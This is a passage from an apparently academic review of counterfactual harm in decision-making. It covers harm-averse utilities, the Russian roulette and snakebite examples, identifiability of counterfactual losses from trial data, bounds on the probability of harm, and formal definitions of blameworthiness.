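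The arithmetic is correct, but any objective that values something besides survival accepts some additional deaths, as a hospital does when it respects a patient's refusal of treatment. Whoever defends the rule has to say what justifies the lost lives. In Dawid and Senn's example, the rule gives up 28 recoveries in every hundred patients, which is a very large loss.

Sarvet and Stensrud add that nobody can check what is gained by following the counterfactual standard. Patients never learn what would have happened to them under the other treatment, so they never learn how well they did by that standard, and nobody can compare two policies on it by direct observation. An individual patient may accept this, but a government that adopts such a rule imposes "an unverifiable metaphysics" on everyone. The objection is weaker where people can find out the alternative outcome, as when an investor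 looks up what the market did, but in most of medicine they can't.

### Two guns and two antidotes

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, test a harm-averse rule on a case with an obvious right answer. Someone has to play Russian roulette with a gun that kills with probability 1/6, but may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. The rule scores the switch −1 if it kills a player who would otherwise have lived, and +1/2 if it saves a player who would otherwise have died. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume the two guns work independently.

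| With the six-chamber gun | With the seven-chamber gun | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +1/2 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected score is 3/42 − 5/42, or −1/21, so the rule tells the player to keep the more dangerous gun.

This result depends on the guns being independent. Suppose instead that the six-chamber gun would kill every player the seven-chamber gun would kill. Switching then kills nobody and saves one player in 42, so the expected score is +1/84, even though each gun is exactly as deadly as before. The rule favours switching whenever the switch would kill fewer than one player in 42.

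Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the guns with two antidotes for a deadly snakebite. The current antidote fails only for the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails only for the seventh with a different, unrelated condition. Doctors don't know who has either condition and can give only one antidote. The chances of death are the same as with the guns, but particular people would survive with the current antidote and die with the new one. Someone might reasonably hesitate to sacrifice them. With the guns, nothing about the player determines in advance which gun would kill him.

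To separate the two cases, Gelman and Mikhaeil propose stochastic potential outcomes. In the usual deterministic version, each player has a fixed but unknown fate with each gun. In the stochastic version, the fate is random, and they value it at the player's probability of survival before comparing the guns. Every player then has a 5/6 chance of surviving with one gun and a 6/7 chance with the other. Switching gains everyone 1/42, and because the rule counts gains at half their value, the score is +1/84. The snakebite victims keep their fixed fates, so the score for changing antidotes is still −1/21.

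In many real cases, outcomes vary both by chance and because people differ. Some headache patients have migraines that never respond to a drug, while for others, whether the drug works is a matter of chance. Gelman and Mikhaeil would average over the chance within each patient but keep the asymmetric weights for differences between patients.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's last example shows how hard it can be to choose between deterministic and stochastic outcomes. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it can arrange to lose those with numbers divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed in advance, as with the snakebite, but the numbers are unrelated to anything that matters about the customers. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat this case like roulette. If so, choosing between deterministic and stochastic outcomes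 is partly a moral judgment about which differences between people matter.

Benedikt Koch, Kosuke Imai and Tomasz Strzalecki reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that the rule seems absurd only because of the setting. They apply the same numbers to a judge who must either release a defendant or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention. The police rearrest 1/6 of released defendants before trial and 1/7 of those given cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14 per cent of cases and causes one in about 12 per cent. A judge may think it worse for the state to do harm by coercion than to fail to prevent a crime. The rule then recommends release, which is a reasonable position.

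The bail example shows that a reasonable person may choose the option with the slightly worse average outcome, but it doesn't yet show that the judge needs counterfactuals. Koch and colleagues point out that an ordinary utility can favour the six-chamber gun if it includes a penalty for switching. Likewise, a judge who values avoiding a rearrest at 1 and assigns a penalty above 1/42 to imposing bail will release the defendant.

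The two judges disagree only when the pairing of outcomes changes. If bail never caused a rearrest and prevented one in 42, the counterfactual rule would favour bail, while the judge with a fixed cost would still release. Anyone who thinks a judge's decision should depend on the pairing has a reason to care about counterfactuals.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Some critics argue that counterfactual preferences are inconsistent, whatever one's moral views. The usual test of consistency comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out axioms in 1944 for choosing between lotteries. In the version that Koch and colleagues use, there are four:

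- Completeness: a person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.
- Continuity: a small enough change in the probabilities does not reverse a strict preference.

People who satisfy all four conditions choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Someone whose preferences run in a circle can be exploited by a "money pump", in which they pay a little for each of several swaps and end up with what they had at the start and less money.

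Sawant and Stensrud devised a tuberculosis case in which a hospital goes round in such a circle if it switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose. They adapted it from a puzzle about dice, where the reason for the circle is easiest to see. Each option is a die, and the numbers run from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects.

| Option | Six equally likely results | Average |
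|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics are worse than no treatment only for patients who would get a 4 untreated and a 2 on the drug. These make up between a third and a half of patients, depending on how the outcomes pair up, and the rest do better on the drug. Replacing strong antibiotics with weak ones also makes between a third and a half of patients worse off. But weak antibiotics are worse than no treatment for everyone who would get a 4 untreated and a 3 on the weak drug, which is between two thirds and five sixths of patients.

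Sawant and Stensrud explain that the circle arises because the rule counts winners and losers but ignores how much they win or lose. A patient saved from death by strong antibiotics counts the same as a patient spared some nausea by weak ones. If life and death are the only outcomes, all gains are the same size and the problem disappears. The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues avoids the circle because it takes account of the size of gains and losses. The case is therefore decisive against rules that only count winners and losers, but not against every counterfactual rule.

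Giving harm more weight than benefit can stop the hospital from switching treatments in a circle. If harm counts more than twice as much as benefit, the hospital never moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics, or from strong to weak, however each patient's outcomes under the different options pair up. A hospital that starts with either no treatment or strong antibiotics therefore keeps that policy. For weights between one and two, the trial results don't determine whether either move is an improvement.

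The ranking by expected utility that Sawant and Stensrud prefer depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking reverses. Both scales keep the outcomes in the same order, and a suitable scale can produce any ranking of the three treatments. Expected utility removes the circle, but someone still has to judge how much worse one outcome is than another.

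### Axioms for outcomes that did not happen

Koch and colleagues observe that the axioms do not specify what the prizes in the lotteries are. In the classical theory, the prizes are the outcomes that actually occur, such as life or death. Koch and colleagues instead define a prize as the decision together with the outcomes the person would have had under every option. "Died on the drug but would have lived without it" and "died on the drug and would have died anyway" are then different prizes, and a person can mind the first more than the second without violating the axioms.

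They prove that preferences over these richer lotteries satisfy the four axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility. The short proof applies the original theorem to a longer list of prizes. Getting back to ordinary utility requires a fifth axiom, indifference to what would have happened under the options not taken. Dawid and Senn's position therefore does not follow from the other four axioms. Dawid and Senn would have to show that rationality itself requires this indifference, but their argument about lost recoveries is a moral one.

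Violations appear when we describe the same preferences by realised outcomes alone. The best-known example is the Allais paradox. In experiments that Koch and colleagues cite, most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, yet most also prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice differs from the first only in that each chance of winning is divided by four, so no utility of money alone can explain both preferences.

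A utility that includes regret can account for both choices. A person who gives up a certain $3,000 and wins nothing knows he would have had the money if he hadn't gambled, whereas in the second pair he would probably have won nothing anyway. Koch and colleagues show that one such utility reproduces both choices and obeys the axioms on the longer list of prizes. This is evidence that people care about what might have been, though it leaves open whether they should.

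Their account of the tuberculosis circle is less satisfying. It includes the alternative in the description of each prize, so "strong antibiotics, where the alternative was nothing" is a different prize from "strong antibiotics, where the alternative was weak ones". No prize occurs in two of the comparisons, so the hospital never violates transitivity. The mathematics is right, but fine enough descriptions can make almost any sequence of choices consistent. The hospital still replaces each treatment in turn until it is back at the first, and it loses money if each change costs something.

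A better answer, which they also give, is for the hospital to give each treatment a single score that takes into account the patient's outcomes under all three, and choose the treatment with the highest score. This rules out the circle that can arise from comparing treatments in pairs.

The drawback is that the ranking of two options may depend on a third, even one that is unavailable. In one of their examples, option A always succeeds and option B succeeds half the time, but the chosen utility makes A worth less if option C would have succeeded. A ranks above B if C has a 25 per cent chance of success, but below B if that chance is 75 per cent. This utility is contrived, and other utilities avoid the problem, but it obeys all four axioms on the longer list of prizes.

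Koch and colleagues also restate a result from economics that leaves little room between these choices. Suppose an agent compares options two at a time, always with the same utility, and treats the two alike apart from their outcomes. If it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever the options and however their outcomes pair up, its utility must be an ordinary utility for the realised outcome plus a term that is the same for both options. That term cancels in the comparison, so the agent chooses exactly as Dawid and Senn recommend.

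An agent that cares how potential outcomes pair up must therefore either risk cyclic preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) or let something besides the two options affect its choice between them. The formula of Richens and colleagues does the latter, because every action's score depends on the default action even when the default is unavailable. No moral argument can remove this drawback, though a designer may decide to accept it.

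### The trouble with averaging first

If counterfactual preferences can be coherent, the roulette example does not force anyone to adopt stochastic outcomes. Koch and colleagues argue that Gelman and Mikhaeil's repair also creates new problems. The repair takes a rule for people who either live or die, coded as 1 and 0, and applies it to the probabilities in between, but there are many ways to extend the rule to those values.

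The outcome is y₀ with the six-chamber gun and y₁ with the other. We can state the rule as a comparison, which scores 1/2 if y₁ is greater and −1 if y₀ is greater, or as a product, ½(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁). The two formulas agree when each outcome is either certain survival or certain death. If we insert the survival probabilities 5/6 and 6/7, the comparison gives 1/2, which favours the safer gun, but the product gives −1/21 again.

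The comparison formula also removes the asymmetry that the repair was meant to preserve, since it only compares the chances of survival with each gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil rejected the classical solution as "too easy" because it gives up the principle of doing no harm, but their own solution gives the same advice for the two guns. This criticism doesn't apply to the snakebite, where they keep people's fates separate and the asymmetric weights still matter.

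Koch and colleagues also argue that a formula violates the independence axiom if it depends only on whether survival is higher with or without treatment. Suppose treatment would save everyone in one town, all of whom would otherwise die, and kill everyone in a second town, all of whom would otherwise live. Treating the first town is clearly better than treating the second. By the independence axiom, treating a population drawn 40 per cent from the first town and 60 per cent from the second must then also be better than treating the second town alone. But treatment lowers survival in both cases, from 60 to 40 per cent in the mixed population and from 100 per cent to zero in the second town, so the formula gives both the same score.

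This counterexample relies on a simplified version of the repair. The formula that Gelman and Mikhaeil use for the guns also includes the size of the difference, so it gives the mixed population a score of −0.2 and the second town a score of −1. These scores satisfy the axiom because the formula ranks these cases by the change in survival, as a classical rule would.

### Whether counterfactuals need a deterministic world

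Dawid and Senn also doubt that potential outcomes exist. They argue that a patient can have a definite outcome under a treatment he never receives only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that follows. Even then, they add, doctors must decide with limited information.

Pearl's theory assumes determinism, at least in the domains where he applies it. If a model contains probabilities, he adds a hidden variable that records how each case would respond to every action, like the coin in the example of the inert drug and the save-or-kill drug. Dawid objects that such variables may not correspond to anything real.

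In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that the hidden variables need not exist, but with Pearl that counterfactuals still make sense. Beckers argues that chance can appear in our models even if the world is deterministic. Suppose a cause, described as finely as possible, has a hundred possible values, each of which determines the effect, but our model records only whether the value is 17. If the value is not 17, the model gives only probabilities for the effect.

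We could restore certainty by adding a variable that distinguishes the other 99 values from one another. But Beckers requires variables to be separable, meaning that any value of one can occur with any value of another. The new variable would then also have to divide the value 17, which we assumed can't be described more finely.

Beckers argues that it is not enough to say the model should have recorded the full value, because nobody has a general criterion for choosing variables well, and useful concepts such as inflation and civil war have no agreed translation into finer ones. This is a persuasive reason to want a theory that can handle chance, though it does not show that determinism fails in any particular case.

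Beckers's own theory applies to models that include every real cause, so any remaining variation in outcomes is due to chance. It assumes that the outcomes under different actions are independent. In the two-drug example, this amounts to tossing a new coin in the imagined world. Dawid has suggested the same assumption, and Beckers shows that another recent theory gives the same probabilities.

On this theory, anyone who has a complete model and knows the effects of each action can calculate how likely a counterfactual is. That would remove much of the gap between the second and third levels, but only where the model is complete. Few medical models would be, and if one leaves out an allergy, the independence assumption will give wrong answers. Beckers thinks completeness is most plausible for systems that people have built, such as manufacturing processes and computer programs, including AI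 systems.

The compromise does not change the roulette player's score of −1/21. Gelman and Mikhaeil already assumed independent outcomes in their first calculation, so the probability that switching kills someone who would have lived is still 5/42. To reach +1/84, they also had to average over each player's chances before applying the asymmetric weights. The order of those two steps is a value judgment that no theory of chance dictates. Koch and colleagues similarly note that their axioms require only a joint probability distribution over the potential outcomes, which can be the same whether each person's fate is fixed or random.

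### Why causing a death might count for more

The moral disagreement is about the asymmetry. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a doctor saves a life either by withholding a drug from a patient it would kill or by giving it to a patient it would cure. A harm-averse rule values the first decision more highly. It treats a death caused by the drug as something the doctor does, and a death without the drug as something the doctor allows. Ethicists have long debated whether that distinction matters morally, and neither trials nor axioms can answer the question.

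Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether medicine observes the distinction. Doctors accept a new treatment as an alternative to an old one when trials show that it is no worse on average. Such a treatment might harm some patients and help equally many others, but prescribing it would still meet the accepted standard of care. They infer that "first, do no harm", as doctors practise it, cannot simply mean avoiding counterfactual harm. But doctors may tolerate hidden harm because trials cannot detect it, not because they think it unimportant. If Richens and colleagues are right about the treatment that kills through an allergy, doctors do object to such harm once they know how it happens.

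The snakebite case is the strongest argument for the other side. A bitten person who knows nothing about her genes has a 5/6 chance of surviving with the old antidote and a 6/7 chance with the new one. If she cares only about survival, she will ask for the new one, and so will everyone else in her position. A doctor who refuses because of the people the new antidote would kill overrides everyone's wishes, including theirs. So an agent acting for one informed and willing patient has good reason to go by expected outcomes. That reason is weaker when the agent imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it, or when, as with bail, the people harmed are not the ones who benefit.

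## How much of counterfactual harm experiments can measure

A designer who wants an agent to weigh hidden harm has to estimate that harm, but trial results can't distinguish the inert drug from the save-or-kill drug. Still, some objectives that refer to unobserved outcomes require only trial data. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) identifies which ones.

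### Objectives that a trial can settle

Koch and Imai work with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. A standard loss depends only on the action taken and its outcome, while a counterfactual loss may also depend on the outcomes the same person would have had under other actions. The risk of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, is its average loss.

The assumption of strong ignorability has two parts. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the action each person receives must be unrelated to their potential outcomes, and each kind of person must have some chance of receiving every action. A randomised trial guarantees both. Ordinary records meet the first condition only if nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome. Strong ignorability lets a researcher estimate how often each action succeeds, but not how often the same person would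 succeed under one action and fail under another.

A counterfactual loss for choosing action d is additive if it has the form

ℓ(d; y₀, y₁, …) = ω₀(d, y₀) + ω₁(d, y₁) + … + c(y₀, y₁, …)

Each ω involves only one potential outcome. The final term c may combine the outcomes in any way, but it is the same for every action, so it never affects a choice. Koch and Imai prove that, under strong ignorability, the difference in risk between every pair of policies is identifiable if and only if the loss is additive. The risk itself is identifiable if and only if the loss also has an additive form without c. An agent needs only the differences to choose the best policy.

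The inert drug and the save-or-kill drug show why additivity is necessary. Their trial results are identical, so if a trial is enough to evaluate an objective, the difference in average loss between treating and not treating must be the same for both drugs. Koch and Imai show that this condition is equivalent to additivity when there are two actions and two possible outcomes.

A harm penalty fails the test. Under the harm-penalised utility, giving the inert drug scores 0.5 and giving the save-or-kill drug scores 0.5 − λ/2, while withholding either drug scores 0.5. The penalty is λY(0)(1 − Y(a)), which contains the product of two potential outcomes, and the average of that product depends on their joint distribution.

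Experiments are enough for some other counterfactual objectives. Suppose a doctor wants to avoid treating people who would have recovered anyway, and deducts ρ points for each of them. Nobody can observe which treated patients these are, but the doctor could instead award ρ points for each untreated patient who recovers, which is observable. For any given patient, the two scores differ by ρY(0) whether or not the doctor treats, where Y(0) is 1 if the patient would recover untreated and 0 otherwise. The same action is therefore best under both scores.

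Koch and Imai prove that with two actions, every additive loss ranks policies exactly as some standard loss does. So when an agent has only two options, either a score based on what actually happened can replace the counterfactual objective, or trial data cannot settle that objective in general.

### A judge with three options

Three or more actions do allow a middle ground. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release an arrestee, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. The loss is 1 for a crime before trial, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention, which always prevents crime. In the invented population, 40 per cent of arrestees would commit no crime if simply released and 45 per cent would commit none under supervision. A judge who considers only these losses detains everyone.

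Suppose the judge also regrets unnecessary restrictions. Detaining someone adds a loss of r if they would have committed no crime on release, and another r if they would have committed none under supervision. Supervising someone who would have committed no crime on release adds a loss of r/10.

| Decision | Costs alone | With regret |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Supervise | 0.58 | 0.58 + 0.04r |
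| Detain | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.85r |

The judge now detains if r is below about 0.35, supervises if it is between 0.35 and 0.5, and releases if it is above 0.5. Each part of the regret involves only one potential outcome, so a trial can measure every number in the table.

No standard loss reproduces this judge's rankings in every population. Suppose more arrestees would commit no crime if released, while the results of supervision and detention stayed the same. The judge would then find detention less attractive relative to supervision, because more of the people detained could have been released without committing a crime. A standard loss compares the two only by their own results, so its comparison would not change. The judge therefore has to state the goal in counterfactual terms, but can pursue it using only level-two data.

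An additive objective still cannot distinguish north from south in the example of Richens and colleagues, because the drugs have the same survival rates in both regions. It also cannot include a penalty for harming the public. Koch and Imai consider adding a penalty p when a person released without supervision commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, or a supervised person commits one they would not have committed without supervision. If r and p are both 0.5, supervision is best only if fewer than a quarter of arrestees would offend under supervision but not without it. In the invented population the share is 20 per cent, but the trial results are consistent with any share from 0 to 40 per cent.

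### Bounds on the probability of harm

A trial still limits how much harm a treatment can do. Let 1 stand for survival and 0 for death. The probability of harm is the share of patients with Y(0) = 1 and Y(a) = 0, who would live untreated and die on treatment. It must satisfy

max{0, P(Y(0)=1) − P(Y(a)=1)} ≤ harm ≤ min{P(Y(0)=1), P(Y(a)=0)}

The upper bound holds because every harmed patient is among both the people who would survive untreated and the people who would die on treatment, so harmed patients cannot outnumber either group. The lower bound holds because everyone who would survive untreated either also survives on treatment or is harmed by it. If fewer people would survive with treatment than without it, the number harmed is at least the difference.

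When 50 per cent of patients survive untreated and 80 per cent survive on treatment, the bounds on the probability of harm are 0 and 0.2, so no trial can distinguish the harmless treatment 1 from the harmful treatment 2. With trial data alone, the bounds are equal only if everyone survives or everyone dies in one arm, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

Researchers often fill in what experiments can't measure by assuming monotonicity, which means that the treatment harms nobody. The share of patients it saves then equals the rise in survival. Koch and Imai extend this to several actions. They assume that there are two possible outcomes and that the actions can be ordered so that each is at least as good for every person as the one before. The success rates then determine the share of people with each combination of potential outcomes, and every counterfactual loss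 is additive.

Assuming monotonicity is little help to a designer who is worried about harm, because it means assuming that the action never harms anyone who would otherwise have been fine. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives the example of physical activity causing diabetes in people who would not otherwise have had it. A researcher may set the probability of this to zero on medical grounds, but no trial can measure it.

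### Acting on the worst case

An agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility should treat if the rise in survival exceeds λ times the probability of harm. Watson and Beckers (2026) point out in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the agent can apply this rule without knowing the exact probability. Treatment is justified if the upper bound on the probability of harm is less than the rise in survival divided by λ.

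For treatments 1 and 2, the rise in survival is 0.3 and the upper bound on harm is 0.2, so treatment is justified in the worst case only if λ is below 1.5. With λ = 2, an agent that acts on the worst case withholds both treatments when no other is available. If the treatment is the harmless one, withholding it results in 30 more deaths per hundred patients and prevents no harm.

With λ = 2, treating scores somewhere between 0.1 worse and 0.3 better than withholding. An agent that goes by the worst case would withhold, because treating could score worse. An agent could instead minimize its largest possible regret, meaning how far its choice could fall short of the best one. It would then treat, because treating can fall short by at most 0.1 and withholding by as much as 0.3. Sarvet and Stensrud observe that such rules can lead to different choices even with unlimited data. Choosing between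 the rules takes a further judgment, which anyone who goes by expected outcomes alone doesn't have to make.

### What patients choose for themselves

Records of what people do when left to choose can narrow the range. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) begins with a trial in which 10 per cent of patients die with a drug and 10 per cent die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. Suppose a survey then finds that all patients survive when they choose for themselves. The drug must have some effect, because if it did nothing, a tenth of the patients would have died whatever they chose. Their choices must also reflect some hidden factor that affects how they respond to the drug.

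In the trial in Mueller and Pearl's main example, 49 per cent of both men and women survive with the drug and 21 per cent survive without it. In a survey, 70 per cent of each sex choose to take the drug. The survival rate among men in the survey is 70 per cent, whether or not they take it. Among women, it is 27 per cent for those who take the drug and 70 per cent for those who do not.

Subtraction gives the missing figures. Men who refuse the drug and survive make up 21 per cent of all men (70 per cent of the 30 per cent who refuse). That equals the trial's entire survival rate without the drug, so none of the men who choose the drug would survive without it. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49 per cent of all men, which equals the trial's entire survival rate with the drug, so none of the men who refuse it would survive with it.

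| Survival rate | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 0 |
| Men who refuse it | 0 | 70% |
| Women who choose the drug | 27% | 0 |
| Women who refuse it | 100% | 70% |

This is the source of Dawid and Senn's figures for men, of whom the drug would save 49 per cent and kill 21 per cent. It would save 28 per cent of women and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation but a man has a serious decision to make, and that the trial alone could not have revealed this difference.

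The men's figures also rule out monotonicity, the assumption that the drug harms nobody. If it held, the survival rate among men who choose for themselves would lie between the trial's two rates, but it is 70 per cent, well above both.

These calculations assume that the trial and the survey draw on the same population, and that the drug works equally well whether a patient chooses it or a researcher assigns it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely make these assumptions, because trials recruit selectively and taking part in one changes patients' expectations.

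### When the two kinds of analysis agree

Mueller and Pearl later cited this example as evidence that good decisions require counterfactual analysis. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) object that the comparison is unfair because Mueller and Pearl use the survey in their counterfactual analysis but not in the interventionist one.

Sarvet and Stensrud measure the drug's effect as the change in the death rate, which averages −0.28 for men. They then split the men by intended treatment and find an effect of −0.70 among men who intended to take the drug and +0.70 among men who did not. The +0.70 is interventionist harm, since the drug raises the death rate in a group that a doctor can identify by asking. It is more useful than the overall harm probability of 0.21 because a doctor can use it to tell which men are in danger. Mueller and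 Pearl had recommended looking for a marker of the men whom the drug would kill, and the men's intentions already serve as one.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general when there is one treatment, one alternative and two possible outcomes. A counterfactual analysis detects harm if the data force the probability of harm above zero, which means that its best lower bound is positive. An interventionist analysis detects harm if the data force the treatment's average effect on deaths above zero. The result has two parts:

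- With trial data alone, the counterfactual analysis detects harm if and only if the interventionist analysis detects it in the whole population.
- With survey data that researchers can properly combine with the trial, the counterfactual analysis detects harm if and only if the interventionist analysis detects it in at least one of the two groups, those who intended to take the treatment and those who did not.

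The agreement follows from how the lower bound is calculated. With both kinds of data, we can take each group in which the treatment raises the death rate, multiply the rise by the group's share of the population, and add the results. For men this gives 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21. If the death rate rises in neither group, the lower bound is zero.

This answers the claim that only counterfactual analysis could have found the danger to men. But both analyses miss the harm treatment 2 does if patients' choices have nothing to do with whether they are allergic to it or able to recover unaided, because the treatment then raises survival in both groups.

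The two analyses can also lead to different recommendations when neither detects harm. Watson and Beckers keep the trial results for men but invent a different survey. Again 70 per cent choose the drug, but now 40 per cent of them survive, as do 47 per cent of those who refuse it. By subtraction, the drug raises survival from 10 to 40 per cent among those who choose it, and from 47 to 70 per cent among those who refuse it. An agent that chooses by expected outcomes would treat everyone.

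The probability of harm could still be anything from 0 to 0.16. With λ = 2, treating everyone is justified only if that probability is below 0.14, so an agent that acts on the worst case would refuse. If the agent could ask patients whether they wanted the drug, it would treat those who did, because the drug could harm at most 10 per cent of them. It would still not treat the rest, because the drug could harm up to 30 per cent of them.

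In other cases, the bounds are enough to decide whether to treat. Dawid and Senn gave an example to show that survey data can leave the probability of harm unidentified. Watson and Beckers calculate that in this example the upper bound justifies treatment for any λ up to 2.33, which includes the value Dawid and Senn used, λ = 2.

Watson and Beckers narrow the range for their own survey by assuming that the drug never lowers anyone's chance of survival, given all the causes at work. This assumption is weaker than monotonicity because a patient may still be unlucky. Using Beckers's independence assumption, they reduce the upper bound from 0.16 to 0.115. An agent with λ = 2 can then treat everyone.

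Data can refute this weaker assumption but cannot confirm it. The assumption also weakens the reason for penalising the harm that remains. If the drug improves or preserves everyone's chances, that harm is due only to chance, like dying from the safer gun in the roulette example. Gelman and Mikhaeil would average over that chance before applying any penalty, so the harm would not be penalised. Watson and Beckers still count the harm but accept that someone who chose λ assuming fixed fates might reasonably lower λ.

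### Recording the intended action before randomising

Researchers can find each group's response by subtraction only when there are two options. With three, the trial and the survey give fewer equations than unknowns. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking patients what they intend to take before assigning treatment at random.

Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl developed this idea in 2015 for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Yang and Bareinboim call the procedure counterfactual randomisation in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*. The researcher observes both the patient's own choice and the outcome of a different treatment, whereas an ordinary trial replaces that choice without recording it.

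The procedure measures how people who would have taken one treatment fare on another. This is a level-three quantity, but the researcher can estimate it by counting cases because the intention and the outcome both actually occur.

People overseeing an AI system could do something similar by logging each action it was about to take and sometimes overriding it at random. The log would add information only if the system's choices depended on something the overseers had not recorded. If a fixed rule determined the choices from recorded inputs, the overseers could learn as much from the inputs alone.

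In 2025, Raghavan and Bareinboim worked out which counterfactual quantities are realizable, meaning that some available set of physical operations can produce samples of them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) makes explicit that the samples must also preserve any dependence between counterfactual outcomes for the same person. Sampling treated and untreated patients separately therefore does not make the probability of harm realizable.

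Yang and Bareinboim describe two collections of realizable quantities, levels 2.25 and 2.5, that go beyond level two but don't cover all of level three. In one of their examples, a diet affects both weight and cholesterol. At level 2.25, a researcher records the diet a person would have chosen, assigns a diet at random, and measures both results.

At level 2.5, the researcher can also give one variable different values for different effects. For example, an experimenter could send two reviewers copies of the same job application that differ only in the applicant's stated age, so that each score responds to a different age. This is impossible with a diet, because a person's weight and cholesterol are both exposed to the same diet. Neither level lets the researcher observe the same outcome for the same person under two different actions, so the probability of harm still can't be measured.

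Yang and Bareinboim also define a graphical model for each of these levels. Each model is a diagram of causes and effects in which every missing arrow represents an assumption, and the same diagram involves more assumptions at some levels than at others. For example, a diagram might show diet affecting weight and cholesterol, with no other connections. At level 2.25, it implies that the diet people would have chosen is unrelated to their weight and cholesterol on the diet they are assigned. Counterfactual randomisation could show this is false.

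At level three, the same diagram also implies that the pair of weights a person would have on two diets is unrelated to the corresponding pair of cholesterol levels. No experiment can test this directly, because nobody can observe either pair. Finding out how people with a given intention respond to a treatment doesn't require this stronger assumption.

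## Blame, responsibility and intention

A designer who penalises harm has to estimate it before the agent acts. Courts and accident investigators assess it afterwards, knowing what somebody did and what injuries followed. They ask who was to blame, how far each person was responsible, and whether anyone intended the result. The formal definitions of blame, responsibility and intention require different levels of causal reasoning, and one of them needs little more than predictions of the effects of actions, although all three ideas sound counterfactual.

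### Blame for what an agent could foresee

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, judge a choice by what the agent could expect before making it. They start from the agent's beliefs, represented as a set of causal models that might be true and a probability for each. To find how much blame action a deserves for an injury, compared with an alternative a′, we first calculate how much a raises the risk:

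δ = max{0, P(injury | do(a)) − P(injury | do(a′))}

We then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action to the agent, such as effort, danger or distress. N is a number larger than any of these costs, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses the agent. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest figure.

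Suppose an action carries a 20 per cent risk of injury and the alternative carries 5 per cent. If both have the same cost, the agent's blameworthiness for choosing the riskier one is 0.15, whether or not anyone is injured. If the alternative's cost is 30 units higher and N is 100, blameworthiness falls to 0.105. The cost term deals with cases like Bob's. He could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so few people would blame him, even though his inaction raised the risk of Tom's death from 0 to 1.

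Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the evaluation of counterfactuals "the key to defining intention and blameworthiness". For blameworthiness, this is true only in a loose sense. Their formula subtracts the probability of the outcome under one action from its probability under another, and a trial can measure both. The result does not depend on how each person's outcome under one action relates to their outcome under the other. A doctor who prescribes either the inert drug or the save-or-kill drug has zero blameworthiness for a death, because the death rate is one half with either drug or with none.

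The cost term, c(a), is less straightforward. It is the utility lost when the cost variables take the values they would have under a and everything else stays as it would otherwise have been. If costs simply subtract from the agent's utility and affect nothing else, only the average cost of each action matters, and the whole definition is level two. But if losing a day's wages hurts the agent more when he is ill, the cost of an action may depend on his wages under that action and his health under another, and no trial records both.

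The definition assigns blame for one outcome at a time. In one example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would cut one person's risk of death to 20 per cent but could not help the other five. Leaving aside any burden of pulling the lever, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for that person's death and none for the other five. For good outcomes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure praise against a default action. Otherwise, if Bob could have shot Tom but didn't, comparing his conduct with every alternative would give him full credit for Tom's survival.

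Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes judge an agent by the probabilities it ought to have had, rather than its own. For example, a drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, or a doctor may have been too lazy to read a drug's warning. Someone has to decide what the driver and the doctor should have known, but that knowledge still concerns only the effects of actions.

### The same injury judged afterwards

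Suppose the agent took the riskier action and somebody was hurt. The victim wants to know whether the safer action would have prevented this injury. Pearl's "probability of necessity" is the probability that it would have. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows that the data usually give only a range for this probability, even when nothing influenced both the choice of action and the injury.

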